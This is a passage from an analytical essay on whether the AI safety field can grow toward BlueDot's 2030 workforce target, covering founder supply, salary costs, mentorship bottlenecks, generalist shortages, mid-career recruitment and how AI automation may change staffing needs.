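The supply of founders is another limit. If new organisations employed 20 people each, it would take 4,900 organisations to create the 98,000 jobs needed to reach BlueDot's 2030 target. With two founders each, they would need 9,800 founders, and Incubator Week has had 50 participants. Larger organisations would reduce that number, but someone would have to know how to run them. Hobbhahn suspected that people with both technical judgement and entrepreneurial skill were rare. He also knew many people who would gladly join an organisation if someone else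 started it, so each additional founder may bring several others into the field.

New organisations need grantmakers as well as money. Even small proposals take staff time to review. If a review costs $5,000, it adds 1% to the cost of a $500,000 grant and 50% to the cost of a $10,000 one. This gives funders reason to give BlueDot a large sum and let it make the small grants. BlueDot's short forms and quick decisions are designed for grants of that size. Hiring more grantmakers isn't simple. One applicant who already made grants at another foundation attributed a rejection from Coefficient Giving to having no record in the field. As Hobbhahn described it, funders may be waiting for good proposals while would-be founders wait for a sign that funding is available.

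### Who would pay 100,000 salaries?

A workforce of 100,000 with an average salary of $100,000 would cost $10 billion a year in pay. Payroll taxes, offices and computing might add another $5 billion, for a total of $15 billion, or $150,000 per person. Hobbhahn's range of $100,000 to $300,000 per person gives a total of $10 billion to $30 billion. The lower end is optimistic, because technical staff at AI companies earn far more than $100,000.

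| Source of money | Amount | People it would employ for one year at $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All BlueDot grants so far | $12.6 million | 84 |
| Outside money raised by Incubator Week participants | $10 million | 67 |
| All funding BlueDot has raised | $71 million | 473 |
| First-year growth on the path to 2030 | $360 million | 2,400 |
| The full workforce | $15 billion | 100,000 |

The first year of growth looks affordable for large donors, but the annual cost more than doubles each year. The three-year grant that Good Ventures lists for BlueDot would employ 57 people if spread evenly over its term. Even the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment would last 20 months if spent entirely on this workforce.

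Philanthropy therefore can't sustain anything close to 100,000 jobs, and governments and companies would have to provide most of them. Some would do so for their own reasons, since governments need treaty negotiators and companies need security engineers. Startups such as Exona can also pay salaries from customer revenue. But BlueDot thinks a nonprofit is often the best form for AI safety work, and that the incentives to do good and to grow a business align well only "in rare cases". If that is right, founders can add hundreds or a few thousand useful jobs, but a workforce of 100,000 would depend mainly on public budgets and on how much AI companies choose, or are required, to spend on safety.

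## Can the field supervise newcomers, and whom does it lack?

Even with money for salaries, an organisation can take on only as many beginners as its experienced staff can train. A new researcher needs someone to suggest a project, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and advise when to drop the project. Supervisors usually have their own research, so every newcomer takes time from some of the field's best people. Critics of large courses think this limit holds the field back more than a lack of recruits does.

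The main evidence comes from MATS, the fellowship program where Erwan mentors. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical research. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, safety businesses, funding organisations and government bodies. He concluded that technical organisations had many talented junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more.

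Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision. They give most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, because a bad hire would use up time they can't spare. This is hard on beginners, who need supervised work to earn such a recommendation. Some large organisations did have the capacity to supervise more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

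MATS passed on six proposals for improving the talent pipeline.

| Proposal | Intended benefit |
|---|---|
| Longer evaluation of candidates | Shows who can work independently, which three-month projects often fail to do |
| Four-week work trials | Let employers screen four to five times as many people, at some cost in research |
| Standard evaluations by mentors | Give employers comparable judgements of each fellow's skills and independence |
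| Practice in large shared codebases | Prepares engineers for the way AI companies work |
| Placements in real policy work | Teach people how government works and build their contacts |
| Broad grounding in strategy | Helps researchers judge which threats and research agendas matter |

Better evaluations and trials would help employers choose people, while the practice, placements and grounding in strategy would prepare newcomers to work with less help. All six could help the field make better use of its current supervisors, though none would directly add more.

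### What employers ask for

BlueDot heard similar complaints from hiring managers at more than ten organisations working on research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers most wanted people who "can hit the ground running", such as an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system or a policy lead who has worked directly with government. Few people have five years' experience in AI safety, so employers would accept someone with a strong record elsewhere who cared about the risks.

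BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable outsiders is a lack of context, meaning knowledge of the risks and of the field, and recommended its own 30-hour course. That makes sense for people who can already lead a team, but the hiring managers' main difficulty was finding such people, and a 30-hour course can't teach someone to lead.

A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations gives BlueDot's courses more support. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several of them thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough AI background for some jobs outside technical research, if the person was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* puts BlueDot's courses first among the programs that respondents recommended, ahead of MATS. The hardest people to find were good chiefs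 of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

Employers in all three exercises wanted people who could already do the job, but they seem to differ on how much experience that takes. The lead roles BlueDot describes would suit someone well into a career, whereas Barnes was encouraged that candidates didn't need ten years' experience or a rare skill.

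The samples were small, and the organisations that chose them had a stake in the answers, since MATS and BlueDot train newcomers and 80,000 Hours advises them. Some employers may have spoken to all three, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. "Several" of 38 could mean four or 15. None of the three published the number of vacancies, or how many more people each employer would hire with one more supervisor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the public evidence on hiring, acknowledges that it relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS.

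### How far supervision could stretch

If 400 of the field's 2,000 workers can supervise others and each takes on three newcomers a year, 1,200 people can enter annually, whether courses and fellowships produce 2,000 graduates or 20,000. These invented figures are fairly generous, since they imply 60% growth in the first year, compared with the 21% to 40% a year estimated from McAleese's counts. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, well above 1,200.

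Growth after that depends on how soon newcomers can supervise others and how many ever do. The table shows the workforce after five years if nobody leaves and every supervisor takes on three people a year.

| When newcomers start supervising | If one in five do | If half do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 21,000 | 79,000 | 411,000 |
| After two years | 12,800 | 21,500 | 40,400 |
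| After three years | 10,200 | 13,400 | 18,800 |

If no newcomers supervised anyone within five years, the field would reach 8,000 people. Reaching 100,000 is arithmetically possible, but about 56% of newcomers would each have to be supervising three others after only a year.

Some evidence suggests that newcomers now get started faster. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, also runs SPAR, a research program that pairs newcomers with mentors. Kairos (2026) used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, but now thinks they need five to nine months. It thinks the main reason is urgency, as more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to start sooner. But the estimate covers perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants, and supervising someone else's work is harder than doing useful work oneself.

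Organisations can also make senior people's time go further. Fellows in the Astra program at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, meet weekly with both a senior expert and a research manager. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's newer mentors. If research managers took over half the work of supervision, the same 400 supervisors could take on the 2,400 newcomers that the first year of BlueDot's path to 2030 requires. That would take 240 research managers, each responsible for ten newcomers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, such managers are particularly hard to find, although a good research manager needn't be a great researcher.

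### The shortage of generalists

Research managers are one kind of generalist, the field's term for people who run programs, operations, hiring, communications or whole organisations. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the lack of generalists had become a bigger problem than the lack of researchers. It found that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may draw hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements. By its count, about 20 fellowships were training researchers that year, while seven programs would train around 300 people for other roles.

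Kairos was launching a program for generalists when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But MATS, which built its reputation on training researchers, has acted on the same view. It has opened a track for founders and field-builders because organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling".

A former participant in a selective pre-university fellowship had made a similar case in 2025. He argued that the field selects people for research ability and then asks many of them to manage or lobby, which may be their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might make an excellent advocate but sees no obvious way into the field. An experienced hiring manager replied that it was easier to teach a researcher to manage than to give a business graduate enough technical understanding to set priorities. That is a good reason to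 promote researchers to lead technical teams, but it applies much less to recruiters or heads of finance.

How much a generalist needs to know about AI safety depends on the job. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but someone choosing fellows or designing a program needs to understand what the field is trying to do. For senior operations jobs, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a choice between juniors who share the organisation's aims and experienced people who don't. Filling these jobs could ease the shortage of supervision, because a good head of operations takes on work that senior researchers would otherwise do. The same review found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders.

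AI auditing may also soon have more jobs than qualified people to fill them. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent auditors to check every year that AI companies follow their own safety practices, and to evaluate models for catastrophic risks roughly every four months. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to run such a system, and that training them may take longer than many realise.

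This evidence partly supports BlueDot. The critics may be right about junior researchers while Erwan is right about managers and auditors. BlueDot also accepts the argument about generalists. Its event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists* calls them the field's biggest talent bottleneck.

A large course can help find experienced managers and operators. If they made up one student in 50, a year with 3,500 students would bring in 70, which is a lot when some vacancies attract five suitable applicants or none. The shortage is therefore a reason to recruit more widely, but it doesn't justify judging a course by how many people it trains, because the other 3,430 students would do little to fill those jobs.

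### Recruiting people in mid-career

Some people want to skip the large course and invite experienced people directly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post, argues that recruiters can identify such people from their past work without waiting for applications. These recruits already know how to manage people or run a campaign, and the post suggests that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach them enough about AI safety to begin. Fellowships suit them badly because few will take a large pay cut for a three-month program with no job at the end.

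The post's model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to identify champion debaters and invited them to two days of talks. For people who then want to change careers, the post proposes a grant, such as BlueDot's career transition grants, followed by help finding a co-founder or advisers. Erwan has suggested similar projects to the fellows he mentors at MATS, such as persuading members of elite military units or product managers at fast-growing startups to join the field.

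One reader doubted that a week of reading was enough for most roles. He also thought some difficulty in getting in was useful because it showed who was committed, although it would also exclude people with families. In 2026 interviews with eight AI safety organisations, several people were more optimistic, saying that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. Neither side has tested this. A simple test would be to ask employers how much help experienced outsiders had needed in their first six months.

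The answer affects how fast the field can grow. If an experienced recruit needed a third as much of a supervisor's time as a beginner, the 400 supervisors in the example could bring in 3,600 people a year instead of 1,200. The field may also have more places to find experienced recruits than it assumes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that effective altruism organisers are almost the only group outside AI safety with experience of field-building. Readers objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have been doing such work for decades.

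### Training outside the field's small organisations

AI companies can also train people, so small nonprofits don't have to train everyone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started a fellowship in December 2024 that gave 10 to 15 people funding and mentors for safety research. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, more than 80% of the first group produced a research paper. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) also lists an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

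Companies can also move their own staff into safety work. MATS found that AI companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for jobs that put safety research into products. These engineers already know the company's systems, so their move takes no time from mentors at nonprofits. Universities can also supervise newcomers, and career advisers have long recommended academic and software careers as ways around the mentor shortage. If companies and universities trained another 1,200 people a year, they would double the intake in the example. But companies will mostly train people for their own needs, and they are a poor place to learn to be an independent auditor or a treaty negotiator.

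BlueDot's own answer is to spend longer with fewer people. In *Programs*, it advertises its Deep Field Fellowship as "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks." Fellows attend full-time in San Francisco, and BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food. The next round runs from February 1 to March 26, 2027. The fellowship is for people who have decided to work full-time on making AI go well and are either new to the field or know only one part of it.

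At 40 hours a week, the eight-week fellowship takes 320 hours, 8 to 13 times as long as a BlueDot course. That leaves time to get to know people in the field and learn things that nobody has written down. The fellowship can't replace years of experience in management or government, so it would probably help most if fellows already had that experience. But such people are among the least able to leave a job and family for two months.

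### Automation and the 2030 target

All of these plans assume that the field will still need many more people in 2030, which is in doubt for routine technical work. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build entire software features. Senior engineers get more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and someone has to rewrite later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with strategic judgement and "research taste", which includes choosing promising directions and deciding what to do first.

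But AI has begun to match experts in part of that skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Computing was limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

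Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

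Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear scores, so they didn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth studying. When they hid the scoring method from two older Claude models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

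Junior researchers compete with such models for senior people's time. A supervisor with a few free hours a week can spend them on a newcomer or on directing AI agents, which may produce something useful the same day. Employers who choose the agents will get more done now, but they will train fewer people who could supervise others in 2029.

Automation also makes it harder to say how many people the field will need. Suppose it would need 100,000 workers at 2025 levels of productivity. If AI let each person do five times as much, 20,000 would be enough. If more capable AI also tripled the amount of safety work needed, the number would rise to 60,000. The effect would also vary by job, since AI is likely to speed up experiments much more than treaty negotiations. BlueDot doesn't say whether its target allows for any of this. Until it does, the target is a poor guide to how many people to train,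 especially for junior research jobs that may have changed or disappeared by 2030.
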